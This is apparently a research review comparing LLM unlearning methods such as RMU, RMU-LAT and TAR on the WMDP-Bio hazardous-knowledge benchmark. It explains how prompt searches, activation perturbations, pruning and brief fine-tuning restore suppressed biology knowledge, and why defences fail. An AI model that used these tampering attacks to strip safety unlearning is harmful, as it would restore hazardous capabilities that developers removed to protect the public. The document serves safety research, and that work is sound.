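Five of the attacks change only the prompt. Two use gradients to search for prompts, a third searches mainly among text to which a language model assigns high probability, and a fourth uses a second model to write and improve the prompt. The fifth uses a prompt written by a person.

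The other six are tampering attacks, which all need access to the model's internals or to a fine-tuning service. One adds a vector to the embeddings of the input tokens, and another adds a vector to the activations at a later layer. A third prunes the model's least important weights. The last three fine-tune the model, one on unrelated text, one on biology text using a small set of added weights, and one on biology text updating all the weights.

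Each prompt or perturbation had to work on every question, so that none could succeed just by making the model output the right letter for one question. Che and colleagues also tried translated questions and prompts with a large number of examples, but dropped both because they consistently failed.

### What the attacks recovered

The table shows the checkpoint with the best unlearning score (explained below) for each method. All columns except the last two are percentages. The recovered shares are calculated from the published scores, which Che and colleagues rounded to whole points.

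| | WMDP-Bio, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share, tampering | MMLU | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 64 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70 | 59 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RMU-LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84 | 60 | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93 | 52 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88 | 59 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
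| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102 | 59 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91 | 61 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19 | 54 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85 | 63 | 7.8 | 0.85 |

The recovered shares under tampering for the two RMU methods are:

RMU-LAT: (64 − 32) ÷ (70 − 32) = 32 ÷ 38 = 84%

RMU: (57 − 26) ÷ (70 − 26) = 31 ÷ 44 = 70%

Rounding in the scores could move each share by two or three percentage points, which is too little to change their order.

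An accuracy of 32% corresponds to answering about 9% of the questions correctly without guessing, and guessing on the rest. After the best tampering attack, the RMU-LAT model's 64% accuracy corresponds to 52% answered correctly without guessing, compared with 60% for the original model. Someone who downloaded the unlearned model could use this attack to recover most of the original's performance on this test.

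Prompt attacks recovered much less. The best one raised RMU-LAT by 7 points and RMU by 8, a recovered share of 18% for each. Part of these gains may not be recovered knowledge, because the best prompt attack also raised the original model, which had unlearned nothing, from 70% to 75%. RMU-LAT's 39% was still the highest score any of the eight unlearned models reached under a prompt attack, one point above ELM's.

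These prompt results are also unlikely to be the worst case, because the searches were general-purpose. A search that Łucki and colleagues adapted to RMU recovered 70% of the lost accuracy on Zephyr-7B.

TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but it also left the model unusable, with an MT-Bench rating of 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1. Among the six methods that left a usable model, RMU had the lowest score after tampering, and RMU-LAT tied with PB&J for second lowest.

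### The unlearning score

A method can look good on WMDP by damaging the whole model, so Che and colleagues combined hazardous knowledge and general ability in one number:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in utility) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25)

Utility is a weighted average of three tests, with the MT-Bench rating divided by 10:

utility = ¼ MMLU + ¼ AGIEval + ½ MT-Bench

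A score of 1 means that the model guesses on WMDP-Bio and has lost nothing else. The original model scores 0 by definition.

The original model had a utility of ¼ × 0.64 + ¼ × 0.41 + ½ × 0.78 = 0.65. The same sum for RMU-LAT is ¼ × 0.60 + ¼ × 0.39 + ½ × 0.71 = 0.60, a drop of 0.05. RMU's utility was 0.59, a drop of 0.06. Therefore:

RMU-LAT: (0.38 − 0.05) ÷ 0.45 = 0.73

RMU: (0.44 − 0.06) ÷ 0.45 = 0.84

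RMU-LAT kept slightly more general ability than RMU. Its lower score comes entirely from the hazardous knowledge it failed to suppress.

MT-Bench gets half the weight in the utility score because it is the only one of the three tests in which the model has to write. If utility were the plain average of MMLU and AGIEval, TAR would score 0.71 instead of 0.09, even though it can barely hold a conversation.

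The weights are still a judgement, and so is counting a point of biology the same as a point of utility. A company that mainly fears misuse might accept losing more than one point of utility to lower the biology score by one point.

The unlearning score also doesn't measure resistance to attacks. ELM had the second-best score, 0.95, but tampering restored all the knowledge it had removed. A developer who chose a method by unlearning score alone would pick RR, which ended at 66%.

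### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of attack overall. Che and colleagues found that on 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also needed far fewer passes through the model, a few dozen at most compared with thousands for the gradient-guided prompt searches.

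One attack updated the weights only once, using biology papers from outside the forget set. It raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was one of the two exceptions, so at least one of RMU and RMU-LAT must have been among the six.

The paper is inconsistent about how long the other fine-tuning runs were. According to its abstract, unlearning "can easily be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning", and the main text repeats this limit. But the appendix lists nine fine-tuning attacks, of which one ran for 25 steps and three ran for 50. The 64% for RMU-LAT is the highest score over all the tampering attacks, so it may come from one of these longer runs and exceed the 16-step limit. This matters little in practice, since 50 steps is still a trivial amount of training for anyone who can run the model.

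A separate test checked whether fine-tuning also gives a cautious estimate of what prompts the evaluators have never seen could draw out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a private prompt attack whose details only the authors affiliated with it knew. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. A company that serves a model over the internet can therefore fine-tune its own copy and treat the result as a rough upper limit on what prompts might draw out.

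Tampering set a high ceiling for RMU-LAT, recovering 32 points, while the best of the five public prompt attacks recovered 7. The gap could mean that fine-tuning overstates the danger from prompts, or that the prompts were weak. Łucki and colleagues' adapted search recovered much more than the public prompts did, which suggests that weak prompts explain at least part of the gap.

The attacks also tended to succeed on the same models. Three combinations of the eleven attack results captured 89% of the variation between models, whereas about eleven would be needed if the attacks exploited unrelated weaknesses. Embedding-space attacks, latent attacks, pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text all did better on models that were more vulnerable to prompts. These correlations are less certain than they would be with 65 independent models, because most of the 65 are successive checkpoints of the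 same eight training runs.

Results on the institute's own biology test are a reason for caution about WMDP scores in general. Across the models, WMDP-Bio accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with those results, so it accounted for about 41% of their variation. After Che and colleagues allowed for this correlation, an attack's gains on WMDP-Bio also poorly predicted results on the institute's test. A return to 64% on WMDP-Bio therefore does not show that a model has regained the same share of every kind of hazardous biology knowledge.

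The results were similar for models trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers attacked nine more versions of Llama-3-8B, eight of which had this training, including one that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT. On each of the eight, at least one attack succeeded, and fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks.

### Attacks on activations

If LAT works as intended, RMU-LAT should hold up better than RMU against the embedding-space and latent attacks, even if both fail against fine-tuning.

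The scores in the table are the highest over all six tampering attacks, so the embedding-space and latent attacks raised RMU-LAT to at most 64% and RMU to at most 57%. These limits are loose enough that LAT could have helped a great deal against these attacks or not at all.

The attackers added the same perturbation to the short instruction before every question, whereas RMU-LAT trains against a separate perturbation for each text.

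### Why did the ranking reverse?

The next table compares the two experiments. For Zephyr-7B, the attack is the short fine-tuning run on two examples, and for Llama-3-8B it is the best tampering attack. Differences are in percentage points.

| RMU-LAT compared with RMU | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio after unlearning | 6.9 lower | 6 higher |
| WMDP-Bio after the attack | 7.3 lower | 7 higher |
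| Points regained in the attack | 0.4 fewer | 1 more |
| MMLU | 1.2 lower | 1 higher |
| AGIEval | 2.1 lower | 3 lower |

In both experiments, RMU and RMU-LAT regained almost the same number of points after the attack, and whichever model started lower also ended lower. If the Llama-3 version of RMU-LAT had started at 26%, as RMU did, and had still regained 32 points, it would have ended at 58%, one point from RMU's result.

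On this reading, the two experiments are compatible. They differ in how far RMU-LAT suppressed the knowledge before any attack, and neither provides evidence that the adversary changes how much an attack restores. This pattern may hold only within the RMU family, since ELM started lowest of all eight methods and ended highest. The close match between the numbers is also partly luck, given how much the Zephyr-7B results varied between runs.

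RMU-LAT was already behind before any attack, so attack strength can't explain the reversal. Stronger attacks explain why both models regained so much more knowledge on Llama-3. The later team fine-tuned on up to several hundred texts instead of two and kept the best result from a set of attacks.

The base model is a more plausible cause. On Zephyr-7B, plain RMU lowered accuracy only to about 32%, which left room for LAT to lower it to the level of guessing. On Llama-3-8B, plain RMU already reached 26%, which is within the range of random guessing. LAT therefore could not repeat the largest gain reported on Zephyr-7B, and RMU-LAT could at best match RMU.

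The perturbation budget is an obvious possible reason that RMU-LAT fell short. In their own experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that too strong an adversary prevented the model from unlearning, and a mild case of this could leave a model stuck at 32%. The right budget probably differs between models, because the typical size of activations does. Che and colleagues started from the published implementations and tuned each method, but their appendix gives the same settings for RMU and RMU-LAT and no budget for the adversary, so it is unclear how much they adjusted the LAT-specific part of the method.

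The choice of checkpoint could add to the effect. The researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score, which is not always the one with the least hazardous knowledge. If a later RMU-LAT checkpoint had brought WMDP-Bio down to 27% but lowered utility by another 0.06, its score would have been (0.43 − 0.11) ÷ 0.45 = 0.71, and they would still have reported the checkpoint at 32%. RMU-LAT also has a harder task than RMU at each training step, so it may have made less progress after the same amount of training.

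The remaining explanation is chance. WMDP-Bio has enough questions that the choice of questions alone would rarely produce a gap of six or seven points between equally good models, but randomness in training could. If Llama-3 models vary as much between runs as the Zephyr-7B models did before relearning, two single runs would often differ by six points. The later comparison had one run per method, and its eight checkpoints can't replace additional seeds because each came from further training of the one before.

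The gap also looks smaller in the rewording tests of *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, where RMU-LAT scored only 2.7 points higher than RMU on the original questions. Those tests may have used different checkpoints from the ones in the table above.

The most likely explanation seems to be an under-tuned adversary or an early checkpoint, on a base model where RMU already worked well without LAT. The MMLU results fit this explanation, because in each experiment the model that lost more hazardous knowledge also lost more of its MMLU score. We would expect this if LAT and the other training choices mostly moved the model along a single trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and preserving MMLU performance. The AGIEval results fit less well, since RMU-LAT scored lower in both experiments.

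Che and colleagues released 64 of the models and their full results, so anyone can compare an RMU checkpoint with an RMU-LAT checkpoint that has the same starting WMDP-Bio score. This would remove the difference in starting points but not the problem of single runs.

### Retests by other groups

Stephen Casper, Aidan Ewart and Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers, so the team that ran the retest overlaps with the original one.

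The overlap makes the poor result somewhat more believable, because people who helped develop RMU-LAT knew how to implement it and had no reason to make it look weak. None of RMU's developers took part, so RMU-LAT is unlikely to have come second because of neglect. But people who know a method well can still choose poor settings for it on a new base model, especially when its developers found it hard to tune.

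Jang and colleagues, who have no connection to either team, ran their rewording tests on a model that Che's team had trained. They therefore tested the unlearning independently but did not repeat it themselves.

Several other groups have repeated the fine-tuning result for plain RMU. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, under a modest attack, an RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B regained 27.4 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and an Adaptive RMU version regained 30.2. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) lists three results for RMU on the same base model, with gains of 23.1 to 31.4 points when the model was fine-tuned on one part of the forgotten material and tested on another. These figures are close to the 31 points that RMU regained in Che's experiment, so that number is probably not specific to one team's attacks.

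None of this extends to RMU-LAT. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* combines RMU with two other defences, but not with LAT. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) is closer to the original experiment because it tests RMU on Zephyr-7B against relearning, but it also leaves out RMU-LAT. It compares plain RMU with a version that uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model to withstand small changes to its weights rather than its activations.

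The nearest independent test of LAT against fine-tuning used negative preference optimisation rather than RMU. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* added LAT to this method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that average robustness rose by 0.03. This is consistent with LAT doing little against changes to the weights, but the result may not transfer to RMU, which works differently.

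A more recent comparison looks like a replication at first sight. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tuned eleven open models on biology text and measured them repeatedly along the way. They argue that a model which holds out for 400 steps is safer than one which fails after 50, even if both end with the same score. At each measurement, they computed

tamper resistance score = (1 − WMDP-Bio accuracy) × general capability

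where general capability is the average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and a science test called ARC. They then combined the scores over the whole fine-tuning run into one figure, the tamper resistance integral.

A version of Llama 3 8B with LAT got 0.321, the best result of the three models with a built-in defence against tampering. RR got 0.297 and TAR got 0.145. But Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such defence, got 0.316. That is only 0.005 below the LAT model, and changing one setting of the attack moved the result for Llama 3.1 8B by 0.022. Each benchmark also had only 100 questions, and Llama 3.1 8B was a later release than the model with LAT.

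A model that kept 60% general capability and never rose above guessing on WMDP-Bio would score 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. No model in the test came near that. A model can also score well because it has little hazardous knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out. This may partly explain why Qwen3 1.7B, a small model without any special defence, scored 0.334, higher than all three defended models.

It is also doubtful that the model with LAT had unlearned anything. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe it only as Llama 3 8B Instruct with LAT, without mentioning RMU. The RR model in their sample configuration is one that Che and colleagues used in their refusal experiments, not their unlearning experiments. If the LAT model was also trained to refuse, it still had its biology knowledge when the fine-tuning began, and its result isn't evidence about RMU-LAT.

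## Does recovery show that the knowledge was still in the model?

The large gains that Che and colleagues got by fine-tuning the RMU-LAT model on biology papers may have come from reactivating knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed, or from teaching the model the answers afresh. The difference matters because an attacker who has to replace lost knowledge needs hazardous text and enough training for the model to learn it, whereas suppressed knowledge might return after a little training on almost any text.

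Several experiments that separate the two explanations indicate that most of the knowledge survived plain RMU. No one appears to have run the cleanest of these experiments on RMU-LAT, so the conclusion there is less direct.

### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose the true date were 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning completely removes the date, the final weights should look the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. As a formula:

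*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

Here *θ* is the weights before unlearning, *U* is the unlearning procedure and *Y* is the answer to the question. *I* is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts so unrelated that knowing most of them doesn't help to guess the rest. They make the model unlearn all of the facts, retrain it on some, and test it only on the others.

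Suppose a developer unlearns the dates of 100 unrelated historical events, and an attacker then retrains the model on 80 of them. On four-choice questions about the other 20, the model gets 5 right before the retraining, as expected from guessing, and 16 right afterwards. The 80 dates can't have supplied the 11 extra answers, since learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help to date the accession of a Spanish king. Guessing would produce 16 or more correct answers less than once in two million attempts. The recovered dates must still have been in the weights, and the retraining must have undone whatever kept the model from using them.

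The researchers used three sets of facts that models learn in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. The first consisted of twentieth-century events and their years. The second came from MMLU, whose questions they grouped into broad categories with little in common, so that they could retrain on some categories and test on another. The third was a version of WMDP without its near-duplicates and skill-based questions. They deliberately filtered it strictly, keeping 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

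They tested RMU, gradient difference (the method called GradDiff in Che's comparison) and training on incorrect answers, mostly on Llama-3-8B. Their main results cover models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. They measured success by

recovery rate = accuracy of the retrained unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the retrained original model

with both accuracies taken on the held-out facts. For pretraining facts, the rate was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back the held-out years.

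The published 88% somewhat overstates how much the model recovered, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model in the invented case gets 18 of the 20 dates right, the recovery rate is 16/18, or 89%, but subtracting the 5 correct answers expected from guessing gives a recovered share of 11/13, or 85%. A model that regained nothing would have a recovery rate of 5/18, or 28%, and a recovered share of zero.

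The three RMU results from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* came from the same design, and final accuracy on the held-out facts was between 50% and 64%.

### The exception for facts added by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger's fourth dataset gave a different result. It pairs randomly generated names with random birth years, which no model could already know, so they first taught the pairs to the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning and retraining, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. If the model knew nearly all the birth years before unlearning, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so retraining recovered little of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse.

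This exception makes the main result more convincing, because it shows that retraining doesn't raise held-out scores automatically. The researchers also ran the retraining on a model that had never been trained on any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy on the held-out ones was 31.2%.

The exception doesn't apply to RMU, whose recovery rate was high even for the birthdays. Weapons knowledge comes from pretraining, so experiments that add invented facts and then unlearn them may make a method look safer than it is.

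The birthday result also shows how sensitive the test is to its data. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the facts. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to remove the duplicates, and most of that recovery then disappeared for the two methods other than RMU.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge they knew was in the model. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Failing to recover facts would be less informative, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that retraining on some would not reveal the others.

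### Recovery from text without the answers

A model is also unlikely to have learned the answers anew when the training text doesn't contain them. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training plain RMU models on general web text returned their WMDP scores to about the original level. Łucki and colleagues trained an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on text from outside the forget set, which raised its WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original 64.4%.

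O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that further training on unrelated text helped with the biology test only when the model had already learned the biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered hazardous biology. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores. The same kind of training quickly undid representation rerouting, with or without LAT, in a model that had learned the biology.

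In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues found that in models unlearned with variants of representation misdirection, fine-tuning on biology text also restored cybersecurity scores, and vice versa. Biology text doesn't teach cybersecurity, so the models probably didn't relearn the subject from it. Unlearning more likely suppressed both subjects in a similar way, so that undoing it for one also undid it for the other.

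Some attacks involve no training. Łucki and colleagues had full access to the RMU version of Zephyr-7B and a copy of the original model for comparison. When they removed certain directions from the RMU model's activations, its WMDP-Bio score rose to 64.7%. In a separate attack, they deleted about 1% of its weights, and the score rose to 54.0%. Deleting weights can't add facts about biology, so this increase is hard to explain unless the remaining weights already held much of the knowledge.

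### Answer cues

The best argument that recovery need not show surviving knowledge comes from Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors and tested it on other questions from the same set. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it was released before the facts were written and so had no earlier knowledge to recover. Questions about unrelated facts can still share patterns that a model can learn, such as the way their writer phrases correct answers.

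WMDP-Bio has such patterns. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models that were given only the answer choices all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. Even the filtered models scored 40% to 41% on the full benchmark, probably through a mixture of these patterns and general knowledge of biology.

An RMU model that scores close to 25% has therefore lost the ability to exploit the cues as well as hazardous knowledge, and some of the points it regains in an attack may reflect this ability. A rise from 25% to 40% on WMDP-Bio would be weak evidence that hazardous knowledge had survived. Scores above 60% are much harder to explain this way, although a stronger model may gain more from the cues than O'Brien's models did.

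Deeb and Roger's test on WMDP has the same gap, because removing near-duplicates doesn't stop a model from learning to prefer long answers. Their test on historical dates is more convincing here, because every answer choice is a year and the model can't use length to pick the right one.

### Formatting and repair

Fine-tuning may also raise a score by getting the model to give valid answers again. Jang and colleagues found that an RMU model often fails to give a valid letter. Doshi and Stickland counted such failures as wrong, so their RMU version of Zephyr-7B began at 14.6% on WMDP-Bio, well below guessing. Part of its rise to 65.7% after fine-tuning must come from giving more valid answers.

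But formatting alone can't explain a rise that large. A model that always gave a letter but had none of the knowledge would score about 25%, or somewhat more with cues. When the unlearned model did answer, it was right 39.1% of the time, still far below its later score. O'Brien and colleagues also gave two undamaged models extra practice with multiple-choice questions, and both improved by only about two points on a version of WMDP-Bio without the easily guessed questions.

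Repair is a better explanation for recovery in models that unlearning has badly damaged. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with gradient ascent had a general accuracy of 26.3%. Fine-tuning raised this to 54.5% and raised accuracy on the unlearned material by 16.5 points. Much of the gain on the unlearned material probably came from repairing the whole model. RMU leaves general accuracy almost intact, so there is less to repair outside the hazardous subjects.

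Measured recovery also depends on how researchers score the answers. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models that had been unlearned with RMU or negative preference optimisation (NPO). Accuracy returned to about its original level when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but it recovered less when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially for the models unlearned with NPO.

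The contrast was sharper for the adapted prompt search that Łucki and colleagues used against RMU. With the text it found, the model scored 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when Feng's team judged what the model wrote. Feng and colleagues also question whether the text merely reactivated knowledge. They calculate that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits and that encoding the correct answers would take about 1,430, so the text could contain answers despite being short.

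The prompt is still unlikely to contain many answers, since the search used only six questions and had no list of the other answers. But it could help the model use cues better. In another experiment, Feng's team created a similar text with the help of a model that had memorised the test. Adding this text to the questions raised the score of a Llama-3.2-1B that had unlearned nothing from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt result is therefore weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than the results from training on unrelated text.

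A model can also score higher on multiple-choice questions without being able to give fluent help with a weapon. Łucki and colleagues found that their most effective attack texts could restore most of the score without making the model usable in conversation. Other texts restored the model's ability to converse, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Why probes found almost nothing

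The near-chance results from linear probes are consistent with the later recovery, because probes read a model's activations, while the surviving knowledge is in its weights.

In a simplified example, a later layer stores a fact as a single weight, *w* = 5, and multiplies it by a signal from the earlier layers. In the original model, the signal is 1 and the output is 5. RMU disrupts the earlier layers, so the signal and the output both become 0. In a second model, someone has deleted the fact, so *w* = 0 and the output is also 0. A probe that reads the output can't distinguish the two models. If an attack restores the signal to 1, the first model outputs 5 and the second still outputs 0.

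A model's behaviour can be equally misleading about what knowledge remains in it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model with random starting weights, trained to give the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the originally bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights.

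The researchers got the same pattern when the skill to remove was multiplication and division. Their models were tiny by current standards, with about 100 million weights in the language experiment, but the comparison shows how fast a model learns the material for the first time. Ordinary relearning tests lack this baseline, and fast relearning is hard to interpret without it.

### From RMU to RMU-LAT

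Deeb and Roger, Doshi and Stickland, Łucki and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues all tested plain RMU. Only Che and colleagues tested RMU-LAT. Some of their attacks fine-tuned the model on unrelated text, but their 64% figure is the best result across all their tampering attacks, and the strongest kind generally used biology papers. Their experiments therefore don't rule out that the model learned the knowledge anew.

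New learning from the fine-tuning text is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because there was so little text. After allowing for guessing, the rise from 32% to 64% corresponds to knowing the answers to about 540 more questions. The fine-tuning runs used at most a few hundred short excerpts, whereas the full biology forget set has more than 24,000 documents. To learn all those answers afresh, the model would have had to learn more than one per excerpt on average. Cues in the questions could account for some of the 540, but then the model would have regained test-taking ability rather than learned new biology.

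RMU-LAT's design supports the same conclusion because, like RMU, it leaves any knowledge stored in later layers in place. Adding LAT could have removed more knowledge than RMU alone from the layers that are changed, but no experiment has measured this. In both direct comparisons, models trained with the two methods regained almost the same number of points, so there is no sign of a large difference.

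The closest evidence from unrelated text is O'Brien's result that representation rerouting failed quickly even with LAT. This suggests that training against perturbed activations isn't enough by itself to remove knowledge rather than suppress it. The result applies imperfectly to RMU-LAT because representation rerouting has a different target for the activations and acts on layers throughout the model.

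Most of the knowledge recovered from RMU-LAT was therefore probably in the model all along. The 88% from Deeb and Roger can't be used to estimate that share, because it comes from other models and includes guesses.

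## Why does fine-tuning undo RMU-LAT, and do other defences hold better?

Fine-tuning probably undoes RMU-LAT because the method trains a model to withstand changes to its activations, while fine-tuning changes its weights. RMU also edits only a few layers, so fine-tuning may have little to reverse. Both explanations are conjectures for RMU-LAT, but researchers have measured how fine-tuning reverses plain RMU. Several newer defences also provide indirect tests of these explanations, because each is designed to remove a suspected weakness.

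Of these defences, only tamper-resistant training (TAR) has been tested against the same attacks as RMU-LAT, in the comparison by Che and colleagues. Results for the others involve plain RMU, LAT added to a different method, or models trained to refuse. So far, keeping hazardous text out of the training data has protected best against long fine-tuning, but it requires training a new model.

### Limits on activations and changes to weights

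LAT's adversary adds a vector of limited length to the activations while the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning has no such limit, because its weight changes accumulate with each step and can affect every layer, including the later ones that RMU-LAT never trains.

The one-number layer used earlier, which multiplies its input *x* by *a*, shows the difference. Suppose LAT has lowered *a* from 2 to 0.5, making the layer less sensitive to perturbations. Fine-tuning changes *a* itself. If *x* is 10, raising *a* by 0.3 changes the output by 3, whether *a* started at 2 or at 0.5. The gradient that drives this change is

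gradient for *a* = (gradient for the output) × *x*

The right-hand side does not contain *a*, so a layer can become less sensitive to its input without becoming harder to retrain.

Attacks on the weights and attacks on the activations still overlap, because any change to the weights also changes the activations. A model that withstood large enough perturbations to its activations might therefore relearn more slowly. But in both direct comparisons, RMU-LAT regained about as many points as plain RMU, so there is no sign that its perturbations slowed relearning.

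O'Brien and colleagues point out that LAT, when combined with representation rerouting, is algorithmically similar to TAR. The main difference is that the adversary can change activations in LAT and weights in TAR. If LAT fails because its adversary changes activations rather than weights, TAR should do better.

### Does it matter that RMU edits few layers?

RMU updates the MLPs in three of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) say this is why the unlearned knowledge is so easy to recover, but they didn't test the claim by varying the number of layers.

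Their own results only partly support it. They tested unlearning on TOFU, a set of facts about fictional authors that researchers first teach to a model. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. After RMU, Llama-3.2-3B scored 14.0. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten questions raised its score on the rest to 88.0. With gradient difference, which can change the whole model, the same attack raised the score only from 19.3 to 45.4.

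However, KLUE, another method in the comparison, updates only 10% of the MLP neurons, and its score rose only to 43.7. Editing a small part of the model therefore doesn't always make unlearning easy to reverse. The number of layers might matter more than the number of weights, since KLUE can choose neurons from any layer. On a second set of facts, about real people, though, KLUE recovered to 57.1%, higher than RMU (52.6%) and gradient difference (48.1%).

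Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, also blame RMU's focus on a single layer. Their method closely resembles RMU-LAT. It finds the attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) that matter most for hazardous text, then trains perturbations to those heads to restore the original model's output.

In their Zephyr-7B test, fine-tuning on ten forget-set examples brought the plain RMU model back up to 48.4% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 64.6% for the original model. They report that their method resisted attacks of this size better, but they didn't compare it with RMU-LAT. It's also unclear from their description how the method works, because the weight-update step doesn't include the perturbations.

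### Changes that fine-tuning reverses first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* traces the problem to the directions in which unlearning moves the activations. Activations vary a lot along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along thousands of others, the minor components. The researchers measured these directions in Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning, after it and after relearning. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along the minor components. The pattern held for RMU and four other methods.

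Their theory predicts that after *T* fine-tuning steps,

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*k* σ² *T*)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction and *k* is a constant. If *kT* is 3, fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change along a direction with variance 1, but only 3% along one with variance 0.01. The proof suits RMU poorly, because it treats the target vector as a small source of noise. RMU depends on a target much longer than the usual activations. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theory.

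The proposed remedy, Minor Component Unlearning, removes the dominant components from each activation before computing RMU's forget loss:

forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖*P*(*h(t)*) − *c·u*‖²

If (1, 0) is the dominant direction, *P* turns the activation (5, 1) into (0, 1). The loss then doesn't depend on the 5, so training acts only on the second number.

The researchers also tried a gradient filter called CIR, which removes common directions from the weight updates. In the table, "before" and "after" mean before and after relearning. The WMDP figures are the average probability, in percent, given to the correct answer, so they aren't directly comparable with ordinary accuracy. The two MMLU figures are for the models that unlearned cybersecurity and biology.

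| | Cyber, before | Cyber, after | Bio, before | Bio, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 52.8 / 45.5 |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 49.3 / 46.5 |
| RMU, CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 | 64.1 / 63.7 |
| RMU, CIR and minor components | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 64.7 / 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.7 / 64.5 |

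Avoiding the dominant components alone lowered RMU's score after relearning by about one point, which is negligible. The researchers tested recovery on about 41 of 203 cybersecurity questions and 29 of 144 biology questions. With CIR added, the recovered share fell from 90% to 45% for cybersecurity and from 62% to 23% for biology. The dominant components may therefore be part of the explanation.

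The best results in the table came from MLP Breaking, which replaces RMU's loss with one that trains the MLP outputs to become perpendicular to their original values. With both additions, it also held up when the attacker used a copy of the original model to restore the old activations, scoring 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology after the attack. That attack is well matched to the defence, but the researchers didn't run it on RMU.

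The main attack made up to 100 passes over the retraining data, but the dataset was small, so the test doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who trains it on thousands of biology papers.

### One suppressor or several

Fine-tuning on some forgotten facts brings back others. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because unlearning adds a single mechanism that suppresses all the facts, so removing it for some removes it for the rest. This fits the finding that RMU adds much the same junk vector on all hazardous text.

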